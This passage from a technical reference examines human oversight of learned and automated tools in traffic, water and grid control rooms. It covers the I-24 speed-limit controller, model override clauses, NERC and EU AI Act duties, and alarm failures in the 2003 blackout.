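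Diversions are the hardest to judge, because drivers sent to a parallel road can congest it and then return to the motorway. In an earlier system on Long Island, traffic swung back and forth so badly that engineers had to fix this before they could evaluate the system. The department warns that a tool could reverse its advice within two minutes during such a cycle.

### How the I-24 controller chooses a limit

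In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score for what happens next. Training adjusts the controller until it picks actions that earn a higher total score. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* describes how Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a controller for I-24.

Every sign uses the same neural network, which receives five numbers: the traffic speed and occupancy (the share of time that vehicles cover the detector) near the sign, the same two measurements for the next sign upstream, and the limit planned for the next sign downstream. From these, the network picks 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. It picks the limits one sign at a time, starting with the sign furthest downstream, so that each sign can prepare drivers for the next.

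The score in training was a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × adaptability + w₂ × safety + w₃ × mobility

The adaptability term penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety term rewards limits that step down smoothly before a queue, and the mobility term rewards high limits when the road is clear.

The researchers trained the controller on a simulated seven-mile stretch with eight signs and one busy on-ramp, where only 5% of drivers were set to obey the limits. They then tested it on a simulation of the full westbound route, and then in shadow running. It began controlling the real signs on 8 March 2024.

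It is unclear whether the controller still learns. The department says its wider decision support tool is now learning from live conditions, but Zhang and colleagues say the controller was trained in simulation and that software releases go through about a month of testing. Operators need to know whether the controller is still learning, because if it is, its behaviour could change without a new release.

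### The fixed rules between the controller and the signs

Four fixed rules, none of which uses machine learning, constrain the limits before drivers see them.

| Rule | Effect | Counted as an override? |
|---|---|---|
| Step-down | Removes any choice more than 10 mph above the next sign downstream | No |
| Speed matching | Replaces some choices of 30 or 70 mph with a limit closer to the measured speed | Yes |
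| Maximum limit | Caps the limit at the maximum for that stretch | Yes |
| Debounce | Removes a single higher limit between two lower ones | Yes |

Suppose the next sign downstream is due to show 30 mph. The step-down rule then limits this sign to 30 or 40. If the controller picks 40 because its first choice, 60, is ruled out, the statistics still count 40 as its own decision. Suppose instead that it picks 30 while traffic is moving at 43 mph. Speed matching rounds the measured speed up to 50, but the limit can't be more than 10 mph above the next sign's, so drivers see 40. The statistics count this as an override, although the sign shows 40 in both cases.

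Zhang and colleagues analysed 34 million decisions from the first six months. The table gives the share that the three counted rules left unchanged.

| Signs and hours | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

The project's headline figure of 98% measures only how often the system's output already satisfied the rules. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* presents it as "98% effectiveness, with minimal need for intervention", but a speed limit can satisfy every rule and still be wrong for the traffic.

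Leaving out the signs with lower maximums is reasonable, because the controller was trained as if every sign could show 70 mph and the cap corrects it at those signs whenever the road is clear. Averaging over the whole day is more misleading, because the average includes many quiet hours when 70 mph is an easy choice. In the eastbound afternoon peak, the rules changed about one decision in seven.

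An earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), covers the first seven weeks and gives almost the same shares, so the need to correct the controller didn't shrink over the six months. It reports that the controller usually slowed traffic smoothly at the back of a queue, and that speed matching and debounce were needed mostly within congestion and as it cleared. It also reports that conditions differed more between the simulations and the road than between one real day and another.

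The speed-matching rule also rules out limits far below the current speed, which can break up waves of stop-and-go traffic. The traffic centre required speed matching so that it could explain the limits to drivers, who can be fined for ignoring them, as NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs go live on I-24 Smart Corridor indicating speed limit changes* reported. A Dutch system based on traffic-flow theory, with no machine learning, resolved nearly 80% of such waves when it was active. For a 5.6 km stretch of I-24, *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) calculated that the best possible speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the delay over eight congested days, but this is a modelled result and real drivers might not follow such limits.

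### When a person corrects the controller

*System architecture for AI-enabled corridor management*, a thesis on the tool's design, proposed giving operators suggestions for speed limits and lane signs. The speed limits are now issued automatically, but operators can set a lower maximum for an event such as roadworks, which the software then applies as a fixed rule.

Operators need to know the order in which the software applies its rules. In the published design, it applies the maximum after a speed has been chosen for every sign. If an operator caps one sign at 50 mph on a clear road, the sign before it may still show 70, leaving a drop of 20 mph between them. The traffic centre's software checks limits before posting them and may catch this. If it doesn't, the operator would also have to cap the earlier sign at 60.

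Fixed rules check all 134 decisions that the 67 signs produce each minute, far more than a person could check. But the rules detect only the kinds of error that their designers anticipated. For example, a faulty radar might report fast, light traffic where a queue has formed. The controller would then post 70 mph, and the limit would pass all four rules, even though an operator could see the queue on a camera.

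The cap on a 55 mph stretch corrects the same known gap in the controller's training thousands of times, whereas an operator who lowers a limit for roadworks adds information the controller didn't have. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often operators made such changes, so the 98% does not measure human oversight. A useful log would separately record operators' changes, rule corrections and choices removed by the step-down rule.

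Operators also use the controller to find crashes. One evening operator set the screen to show only signs with reduced limits, and a morning operator said staff often spotted crashes there before the police received a call. Across 546 unexpected slowdowns in the first half of 2024, the controller responded within a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older rule-based algorithm. For the 337 slowdowns that operators had also logged, their reports came more than nine minutes after the slowdown began. Operators may log a problem well after noticing it, so this delay isn't a fair measure of their reaction time. A reduced limit doesn't show what caused a slowdown, so operators still have to confirm the cause on camera.

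### Better warnings, but less certain safety gains

The strongest evidence for the learned controller comes from comparing its warnings with those of the older algorithm, which ran on the same traffic without controlling the signs. If a vehicle slowed below 30 mph between two signs, the sign before the slowdown should have shown 30. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the learned controller's output was correct in 88.6% of these cases, compared with 74.4% for the older algorithm. Both had a false-warning rate of just under 2%.

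The researchers measured vehicle speeds with 276 roadside cameras. The controller's success rate appeared to be 98.0% when they judged it by the radar data it normally uses, so most of the missed warnings did not show up in that data. Feeding the camera data into the controller raised its real success rate to 94.0%. About half of the misses therefore came from coarse input data, and correcting the posted limits would not fix the data itself.

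The effect on crashes is harder to establish. In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, Gu and Han (2025) evaluated the signs separately from the project team. In the table, a secondary crash is one caused by an earlier incident, often in the queue behind it.

| Source | Periods compared | Change in crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Years before and after the signs went live in June 2023 | 14% fewer when limits were reduced, 12% more at other times, 50% fewer secondary crashes |
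| Gu and Han | Before and after the signs went live | 14.0% fewer rear-end crashes, 13.8% fewer secondary crashes |
| Tennessee Department of Transportation | March to December 2024 and the same months of 2021 and 2022 | 16% fewer primary crashes, 23% fewer rear-end crashes |

Zhang and colleagues report a 26% reduction in their abstract, which is probably the 14% fall added to the 12% rise. Their monthly figures add up to about 42 crashes in each year, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The learned controller was in use for only the last 15 weeks of the second year. The counts come from the operators' log, which over five months contained only 56% of the crashes that cameras detected. Since operators found a larger share of crashes after the signs went live, the comparison may understate the improvement.

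The department's figures for the learned controller's period don't separate its effect from other changes on the road. Primary crashes had already fallen by 18% in the signs' first summer, before the controller took over, and then barely changed from September 2023 to February 2024. The department also says crash costs rose by 14% under the learned controller, mainly because of serious injuries. That doesn't fit its counts, which show three more serious-injury crashes and one fewer fatal crash. At the department's prices, those two changes together would have reduced the cost by about $9 million.

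Journeys did not get faster after the signs were switched on. Gu and Han found that peak congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. They suspect the system's cautious settings, but westbound traffic had also grown by 10.3%. Drivers in the fast lane followed the limits least, especially on the way into Nashville in the morning, so even a well-chosen limit had less effect in that lane.

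### Response plans that wait for approval

Integrated corridor management means running a motorway, its parallel roads and public transport as one system. In 2013, Dallas and San Diego began using decision support tools that recommend response plans for congestion, according to *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Sites*. Such tools have mostly relied on traffic simulation, which takes minutes to compare plans, rather than machine learning. The Dallas system chooses from preapproved plans, according to the National Academies' *Documentation for Integrated Corridor Management Deployments*. The agencies there have largely agreed on acceptable diversions before a crash happens, which leaves the operator to judge whether a plan suits the incident.

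On I-24, the tool emails the cities along the route a request to confirm changes to their traffic signals. This protects each city's control over its own streets, but a plan that can be ready in seconds may still have to wait for a reply. The department's evaluation did not cover the diversion function because of construction delays, so the function's effect on traffic is unknown.

The department wanted to know what percentages of the tool's suggestions operators changed and ignored. It reports that both were low, but bases this on interviews and gives no counts. Only one of the four published interviews covers the suggestions. The morning operator rated them five out of five and said the tool routinely offered the expected plan. These answers concern the period before March 2024, when the tool still followed fixed rules, so they are not evidence about the learned version.

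Low percentages would be a doubtful sign of success anyway, just as high use rates are at treatment plants, and for the same reason. The department nevertheless lists less operator intervention as a goal in its evaluation plan and states there that the system must "get the operator to do it". It also intends the tool to learn from operators' decisions, so accepting a poor plan could make the tool more likely to recommend it again.

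## Setting out who may override the tool, and when

Every tool described so far lets the operator intervene, for example by deleting a battery's instruction, entering a different alum dose or capping a speed limit. Whether operators do so on a night shift depends partly on the control room's written procedures. An operator who isn't sure whether stopping the tool requires a manager's permission, or what the pumps will do once it stops, has good reason to leave it running.

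### What a written procedure has to settle

The procedure should name the role on each shift that may override the tool, and list the outputs that role may override. On NESO's platform, if the battery desk engineer deletes 80 MW and can't replace it, the national engineer has to find it elsewhere, so the procedure should require a call between them.

Whether operators should need permission to override the tool is harder to settle. A second person can catch a mistaken override before it affects dozens of plants, but asking takes time, and operators who have to ask will probably override less often. One workable compromise is to let operators stop a tool or act within fixed limits on their own, and require permission only outside those limits. A water operator could then raise a chlorine dose without asking but would need a supervisor's agreement to set it below the minimum. On a grid the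 safe direction is less obvious, because raising one plant's output can relieve one line and overload another. A grid operator could instead be free to send any replacement instruction that passes contingency analysis.

Operators also need to know what the equipment does when they reject an output or stop the tool and then do nothing else.

| Tool | What may happen next | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
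| Dispatch optimiser in approval mode | Plants keep following the last accepted instructions | A way to instruct plants by hand |
| Learned load forecast | The market software keeps using an old forecast | A named substitute model |
| Learned chlorine controller | The pump holds its last setting | A fixed formula that follows the flow |
| Learned speed limits | Signs keep the last limit or go blank | The older rule-based algorithm on standby |

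Even "hold the last setting" is ambiguous, because it can mean holding the chlorine feed rate or the dose. Suppose a plant treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour and adds 5.2 mg/L of chlorine, or 5.2 kg an hour, so that 2.5 mg/L remains after half an hour. The operator stops the controller just before the morning peak, and the flow rises to 1,500 cubic metres an hour. If the pump keeps feeding 5.2 kg an hour, the dose falls to 3.5 mg/L and about 1.7 mg/L remains after half an hour. To hold the dose at 5.2 mg/L, the pump has to speed up with the flow.

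### A model clause for approval mode

This clause is for an optimiser that proposes instructions for batteries and small units on a grid. The thresholds are examples, and each control room would have to set its own.

1. The dispatch engineer on shift may remove any proposed instruction, reject the whole set or instruct units by hand. The engineer needs no permission and does not have to prove that the proposal is wrong.
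2. A proposed instruction has no effect until the engineer accepts it. Until then, units follow their last accepted instructions. An engineer who rejects a set must check whether those instructions are still safe and replace any that are not.
3. Before sending a manual replacement of more than 100 MW, the engineer runs contingency analysis, unless the delay would be more dangerous than the replacement.
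4. If a rejection leaves the zone more than 50 MW from its target, the engineer tells the national balancing engineer at once, by voice.
5. An engineer who rejects three sets in a row for the same reason switches the tool to advisory mode and tells the shift manager.
6. The software saves the proposal, its inputs, the tool's version, the engineer's screen and the instructions sent. The engineer records a reason by the end of the shift.
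7. The engineer may return the tool to approval mode once the cause is known and has gone. If the cause is unknown, the shift manager decides, after support staff have tried the tool in shadow running.
8. Managers may not rate an engineer by the number or cost of rejections. A reviewer who examines a decision must judge it by what the engineer could see at the time.

### A model clause for automatic mode

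This clause is for a machine-learning chlorine controller at a treatment plant. In automatic mode the controller keeps acting while the operator thinks, so the clause has to cover fallbacks in more detail.

1. The operator on duty may take over the dose at any time, on site or remotely, without permission. Anyone on site who sees immediate danger may press the stop button.
2. When the operator takes over, the dose stays at its current value in mg/L, and the pump continues to follow the flow. The controller cannot change the dose until someone restores it.
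3. If someone presses the stop button, or the controller loses its chlorine reading or sends no output for two minutes, the plant switches to the fixed dosing formula and sounds an alarm. The switch does not wait for the operator.
4. The fixed upper and lower limits apply in every mode. The operator needs the supervisor's permission to go outside them.
5. The operator tells the supervisor within 15 minutes. If water with a wrong dose has already left the dosing point, the operator immediately tells the people who can hold it back.
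6. The software saves the controller's inputs, version and output, the dose added and the time of every change of mode. The operator records the reason.
7. The operator may restore the controller within 30 minutes if the cause was a known fault and staff have fixed it. Otherwise the supervisor decides, after shadow running and a hand sample.
8. The controller never restores itself. For the first hour after someone restores it, it may change the dose by at most 0.2 mg/L every ten minutes.
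9. At handover, the outgoing operator reports any override still in place, and the incoming operator confirms it.

Unlike a forecast adjustment, which should expire, a stopped controller should stay off, because the fault that led the operator to stop it may still be there. For the same reason, the American guidance for unattended water plants does not allow a plant to restart by itself after a major alarm.

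Strict rules on restoring a tool can discourage operators from stopping it, because leaving it on is easier than waking a supervisor and filling in forms to turn it back on. Both clauses therefore let an operator acting alone restore the tool when the cause is known.

### What binds American grid operators

American grid organisations have binding duties that affect overrides, although NERC didn't write them with machine learning in mind. Under TOP-001-6, NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, each transmission operator (the organisation that runs the high-voltage lines) and balancing authority (the organisation that matches supply to demand) must act, or instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable. This duty applies whatever the software recommends, so if a line is overloaded and the optimiser proposes nothing, the organisation still has to relieve it.

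Others must follow those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would break a safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirement. They must say so if they can't comply. A conflicting recommendation from an optimiser isn't one of the exceptions, so a balancing authority can't refuse a transmission operator's instruction because its own software recommends a cheaper plant.

IRO-001-4 applies the same structure one level up, to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area. The version that NERC submitted to FERC classed a coordinator's failure to act as a severe violation, along with a recipient's failure to follow its instructions or to report being unable to follow them. Operator logs and voice recordings can serve as evidence of compliance, so a log that explains an override also helps in an audit.

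Under the NERC standard TOP-001-6, operators on shift must have the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring, assessment and control equipment. A learned tool that helps assess the grid would probably fall under this, so its supplier shouldn't take it down for an update without asking the control room. The standard also requires organisations to tell their reliability coordinator about unplanned outages of such tools that last 30 minutes or more. The grid must be assessed at least every 30 minutes, so if an operator stops the tool that normally does this, the control room has at most half an hour to do it another way.

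NERC's standard COM-002-4 requires anyone who receives a spoken operating instruction to repeat it, and the person who gave it to confirm that the repetition is correct. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, which doesn't obviously include a dispatch signal that software sends without anyone approving it. When dispatch moves from telephone to automatic, a second person no longer has the chance to ask, "Are you sure you want 500 MW?" Limits on the size and speed of automatic instructions can replace part of that check.

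NERC's non-binding 2024 white paper recommends that the operator have the "final input", which none of these standards requires for every decision. The recommendation can't apply literally to automatic generation control, which acts every few seconds, so for automatic tools, final input has to mean the power to set limits and stop the tool.

NERC gives each revision of a standard a new number, so an override procedure should cite the version it relies on. Someone should check that version against NERC's current list at each annual review.

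### Oversight under the EU AI Act

European law comes closer to granting operators a right to override, but only for some tools. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text of the AI Act on human oversight. The supplier of a high-risk system must deliver it in a form that allows the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
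- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The last item needs engineering work because a safe state isn't always an idle one. At a wastewater plant, "stop" has to mean switching to simpler control.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Employers must tell affected workers before using such a system in the workplace.

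These duties were due to apply in August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Switching a tool from advisory to automatic mode would probably count as a significant change, while routine retraining of a load forecast probably wouldn't.

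Lawmakers postponed the date partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A utility buying a tool now therefore has to interpret "effective oversight" largely for itself.

### Is a forecast a safety component?

Annex III covers AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that is meant only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

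The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. The consultation on the draft closed before the amendments became law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that a system falls into the category only if the organisation using it is officially designated as a critical entity. The same pump controller could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one.

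The examples in the table come from the European Commission, and the briefing helps to sort them.

| Tool | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Forecast of electricity demand | No |
| Forecast of grid imbalance for each 15 minutes | No |
| Warning of a likely outage, sent to the grid control room | No |
| Detection of anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Water pressure sensor | Yes |
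| Prediction of sewage overflow that affects drinking water | Yes |
| Control of traffic lights based on observed traffic | Yes |
| Traffic analysis that doesn't trigger any change | No |

The sewage example shows that a forecast can be a safety component. Under the draft, this depends on how directly an error could lead to harm. The European Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, but finds no direct link to harm. That conclusion is reasonable where operators compare several forecasts and hold reserve against errors. It is less convincing where market software uses one forecast every five minutes and the reserve calculation relies on the same model. If that model is badly wrong, the forecast and the reserve meant to cover its errors can both be too low.

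The outage warning is a weaker example. The Commission reasons correctly that a false warning doesn't cause an outage, but the tool can also fail to warn. Operators who have come to rely on it may stop looking for the signs themselves, in which case a missing warning does contribute to the outage. The tool is also hard to distinguish from the high-risk anomaly detector, since both alert a person when something looks wrong. A supplier could describe much the same software either way, and the classification depends heavily on the supplier's stated purpose.

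As a result, the Act may not cover many of the tools for which automation bias matters most. Article 14 highlights this bias in systems that provide information or recommendations, but the draft leaves demand forecasts and many advisory tools outside the high-risk category. A European version of the I-24 speed controller would probably count as high-risk because it changes the signs itself.

An optimiser that doesn't learn may still fall under the Act. The European Parliament and Council include systems based on "search and optimisation" in a list of the types of AI that assessment bodies can apply to check, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some well-established optimisation methods. A utility should get legal advice on each optimiser rather than assume that the Act covers only machine learning.

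### Security guidance and state rules

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to keep people responsible for safety decisions, to plan for the AI system's failure in their existing safety and incident procedures, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary. Its main value for an override procedure is that it links human control to security. A stop button that sends its command through the same network as the tool may fail in the same cyberattack, so operators need a way to stop the tool without using that network.

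Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act is binding but requires less. Anyone who deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A plan written to meet federal requirements also counts. A company could probably comply without specifying which operator may stop the tool, so it would be useful to add the model clause for automatic mode to its policy.

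New York's regulator ordered an inventory in September 2026 and is still finding out which tools its utilities use. To show how much control people have, the inventory would have to include more than product names. For each tool, it would have to state whether the tool only gives advice, acts after approval or acts on its own, which role may stop it, and what takes over when it is stopped. An auditor could then choose a few tools, visit the control room at night and ask the person on shift to explain how to stop them.

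### Why operators may not use the right

Cost targets, such as NESO's for its skip rate, are one reason. In the earlier dispatch example, doing without battery B cost an extra £1,080 an hour. Suppose each such rejection lasts an hour and one in 200 prevents a failure costing £1 million. Two hundred rejections then cost £216,000 and save £1 million, so the engineers are right to make them. But a manager reviewing them one at a time will see 199 that cost money and had no visible benefit.

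Fear of blame also discourages overrides. An operator who overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong may be blamed alone, while one who follows it into a failure shares responsibility with its designers, its supplier and the managers who bought it. A promise not to punish reasonable overrides helps only if managers keep it when one proves expensive. They should also question some acceptances, because accepting becomes the easy choice if operators have to give reasons only when they reject a recommendation.

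Operators also hesitate when they can't tell why a tool produced its output. An optimiser's output can usually be explained by its limits and prices. For example, generator C gets 20 MW because generators A and B are already at full output. A neural network has no such limits and prices to refer to, but software can rerun it with earlier inputs to estimate what changed the forecast. Suppose the demand forecast has risen by 900 MW since the last run. If rerunning the model with the old temperatures gives a rise of only 250 MW, the new temperatures account for about 650 MW, and the operator can check the thermometer readings. This estimate is approximate because temperature interacts with the other inputs.

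Incomplete records make all of this worse, because operators can't defend a decision that nobody can reconstruct. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, uses the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. The test is whether, six months later, the organisation could show what the clinician saw, how confident the system appeared and which version of the model was running. The same test suits a control room, and the table applies it to the engineer who rejected battery B, using invented readings.

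| Item | Thin record | Record a reviewer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Not saved | B to supply 80 MW at £75 |
| Reason | "Security" | Running B would overload a line if another tripped |
| Evidence on screen | Not saved | Contingency result from 17:42, line at 96% of its limit |
| Action | B not used | C and D each supply 40 MW more |
| Tool | Not saved | Software version, demand prediction and unit data |

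A reviewer can calculate the extra £1,080 from the first record, but needs the second to repeat the contingency analysis and check whether the danger was real.

Storage costs don't justify leaving detail out of the log. An optimiser that runs every five minutes runs about 105,000 times a year. If each run has 5 MB of inputs and outputs, a full year takes up about half a terabyte. Most of the record can be automatic, so the operator only has to add the reason. The six-month minimum in Article 26 is too short to compare one winter with the next, and the Wivenhoe litigation lasted about ten years. A year would be a better minimum, with longer storage for any event under investigation.

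### When there is no time to override

An override can prevent harm only if it takes effect soon enough:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to work < time until harm

In the coagulant example, the last term on the left was the problem because underdosed water had already flowed downstream. On a grid, the right-hand side can be only seconds.

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, published a factual report that October. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped and disconnected 355 MW of generation. More plants disconnected near Badajoz about 19 seconds later, and others followed elsewhere, bringing the total lost to more than 2,500 MW. Some of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, which helps hold voltage down. Losing them raised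 the voltage, which tripped more plants. By 12:33:24 both countries' grids had collapsed.

The grid was down 27 seconds after the Granada trip. An operator who needed 10 seconds to notice the problem, 30 to understand it and 20 to act would still have been trying to understand it. Repeating an instruction over the telephone would add to the delay. The sequence didn't involve machine learning, and a right to override a tool would not have stopped it.

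Operators had more influence earlier. During the preceding half hour, they saw two periods in which power and voltage swung back and forth. They reduced exports to France and switched more lines into service, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. The Spanish government's inquiry found that too few plants able to control voltage were running. One such plant had become unavailable the evening before, and the system operator had not replaced it. The inquiry also found that some plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

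Large computing sites can cause a similar problem on the demand side. In July 2024, a faulty line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power under their own protection settings. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand within about 80 seconds. Planning studies had not predicted the many such events that NERC has studied since 2022. NERC's alert of May 2026 sets out seven actions for grid organisations, according to the draft in its *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) papers. Companies had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions.

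Most of the seven actions concern work done long before a shift. Planners should find out at what voltage each site disconnects, how long it waits and how it reconnects, and then study what happens if several sites disconnect together. Grid owners should test new sites before they start up and install recorders that capture faults. They should also change the grid so that an ordinary fault that protection has cleared doesn't disconnect computing sites. Only one action, setting up a direct line of communication between grid operators and the sites, is mainly for the control room.

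That line is most useful in the minutes after the event. If 1,500 MW came back all at once, it would cause a second disturbance. At an agreed 50 MW a minute, the load returns over half an hour, and the operator can raise power station output to match. The simple load-forecasting model from the start of this reference adds half of its latest error to its next forecast, so after a 1,500 MW loss of load, its next forecast would be 750 MW too low. If the sites are due back within the hour, the operator should cancel that correction.

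Any automatic tool needs similar preparation, because it can do damage before anyone stops it. If a dispatch tool can change the flow on a line by 100 MW a minute, and an operator takes three minutes to notice a fault and stop the tool, it can add 300 MW in that time. If the line has only 150 MW to spare, the designers have to limit the tool to 50 MW a minute, keep more capacity free on the line or install a fixed rule that stops the tool sooner. The procedure should also let the operator on shift act before a fault occurs, by tightening those limits or switching the tool to approval mode whenever the grid looks fragile, even if every recommendation so far has been sound.

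## Designing alarms for the system and for the tool

Operators can tighten a tool's limits before a fault only if they have some sign that the grid or the tool is in trouble, and control rooms rely on alarms to provide it. Three kinds of alarm need separate treatment because each calls for a different first response.

| What is wrong | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The physical system is in trouble | A line carries 104% of its limit | Relieve the line |
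| A tool predicts trouble | A model forecasts an overload in 20 minutes | Check the inputs and prepare a response |
| The tool is unreliable or has stopped | The model last received data 12 minutes ago | Stop relying on it and use the fallback |

An alarm for physical trouble usually comes from a fixed rule that compares a measurement with a limit. A prediction comes from a learned model or a calculation such as contingency analysis. Designers most easily forget the alarm for the tool itself, because a stopped tool looks the same on the screen as one with nothing to report.

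### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility where the alarm software stopped without the operators knowing. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

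| Time | Event | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | No new alarms appear |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree, trips and reconnects | A neighbouring utility, AEP, calls at 14:32, but they have no alarm and don't pursue it |
| 14:41–14:54 | The main alarm server fails, then its backup | IT staff receive automatic pages but don't tell the control room |
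| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rating | Nothing |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarm software stays frozen | Nothing |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips at 88% of its rating | Voltages are falling and customers have problems |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good | AEP calls again at 15:45 |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff about the computer problem | The alarms are not working |
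| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins | The system is in serious trouble |

The alarm program had stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved to the backup as designed. The backup failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take 59 seconds. Strip charts on the wall kept scrolling, but the pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line.

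Most of the energy management system was still collecting correct measurements and sending them to neighbouring control rooms, so the operators could have searched the displays by hand if they had known that the alarms had failed. But they took the absence of alarms as evidence that their power system was healthy. When AEP called at 15:19 to confirm that the line had tripped at 14:27, the operator answered that FirstEnergy had received no alarms and saw no problem. An operator first told the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

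MISO, which oversaw reliability in FirstEnergy's area, also had a silent failure. At about 12:15 its state estimator stopped giving usable results because the model had the wrong status for one line. An analyst switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes, corrected the status and got a good result, but went to lunch without switching the timer back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40. The estimator then failed again because the model still included another line that had tripped, and it didn't return to normal until 16:04. An alarm for a missed run would have sounded soon after 13:07, when the last good contingency analysis finished.

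Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blames people and organisations, including those responsible for keeping trees away from the lines. FirstEnergy didn't routinely run contingency analysis, so even with an alarm, its operators might not have understood how serious the first line trip was. But an alarm at 15:05 would have given them 26 minutes before the next line tripped. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force judged that about 40 minutes after 15:05, even disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers might have been too late. According to its modelling, disconnecting 500 to 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have saved the Sammis–Star line.

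### Monitoring the alarm software

After the blackout, a NERC task force on real-time tools recommended telling operators whether their alarms are available. This became mandatory more than a decade after the blackout. NERC's *TOP-010-1* requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a monitor that notifies their operators when the alarm processor fails, and *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of reliability coordinators.

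NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples of ways to detect that an alarm program has stopped. In a simple heartbeat, the alarm program increases a counter every ten seconds, and a second program sounds an alarm if the counter hasn't changed for 30 seconds. NERC dropped the word "independent" from an earlier draft, so the monitor can be part of the same energy management system as long as it doesn't fail together with the alarm program. Running the monitor on a separate computer is still safer, because a monitor on either of the FirstEnergy servers that failed in 2003 would have stopped as well.

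The monitor also has to test whether alarms reach the operator. When FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, the diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. A monitor that checked only whether the program was running would have missed the fault. A better monitor would send a test alarm through the whole chain every minute and confirm that it appears on the operator's screen.

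Control rooms have since lost other tools in ways a heartbeat wouldn't detect. NERC's *Back Office EMS Support Tools Impact Real Time Situational Awareness* (2018) describes a utility where staff working on a back-office study accidentally disabled half of the control room's contingency lists. The state estimator's time stamp was still valid, so the remaining results looked current. The utility discovered the problem only when its reliability coordinator called about a particular contingency. An alarm on the number of contingencies tested would have caught the problem sooner. If the tool normally tests 2,000, the alarm should sound when a run covers only 1,000.

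In another case, a state estimator stopped solving and the utility never found out why, because it hadn't been saving the data needed to investigate. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) reports that the reliability coordinator's estimator was still working, so the coordinator's contingency analysis was available as a substitute. The utility later wrote a troubleshooting guide for its operators and began saving cases more often.

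PJM (2025) summarises a NERC case in which a communication failure between control centres led to a loss of monitoring and control. The lessons include heartbeat signals, contingency plans and enough servers to avoid "split-brain", in which two parts of a redundant system lose contact and each operates as the primary.

Operators also need to know, before a failure, when to stop relying on a tool that still produces results and what to use instead. ReliabilityFirst (2023), one of NERC's regional bodies, asks utilities at what point their operators can no longer rely on the state estimator. It also asks them to identify offline tools, train on them and work out how to get the reliability coordinator's contingency results.

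### Alarm rates, floods and priorities

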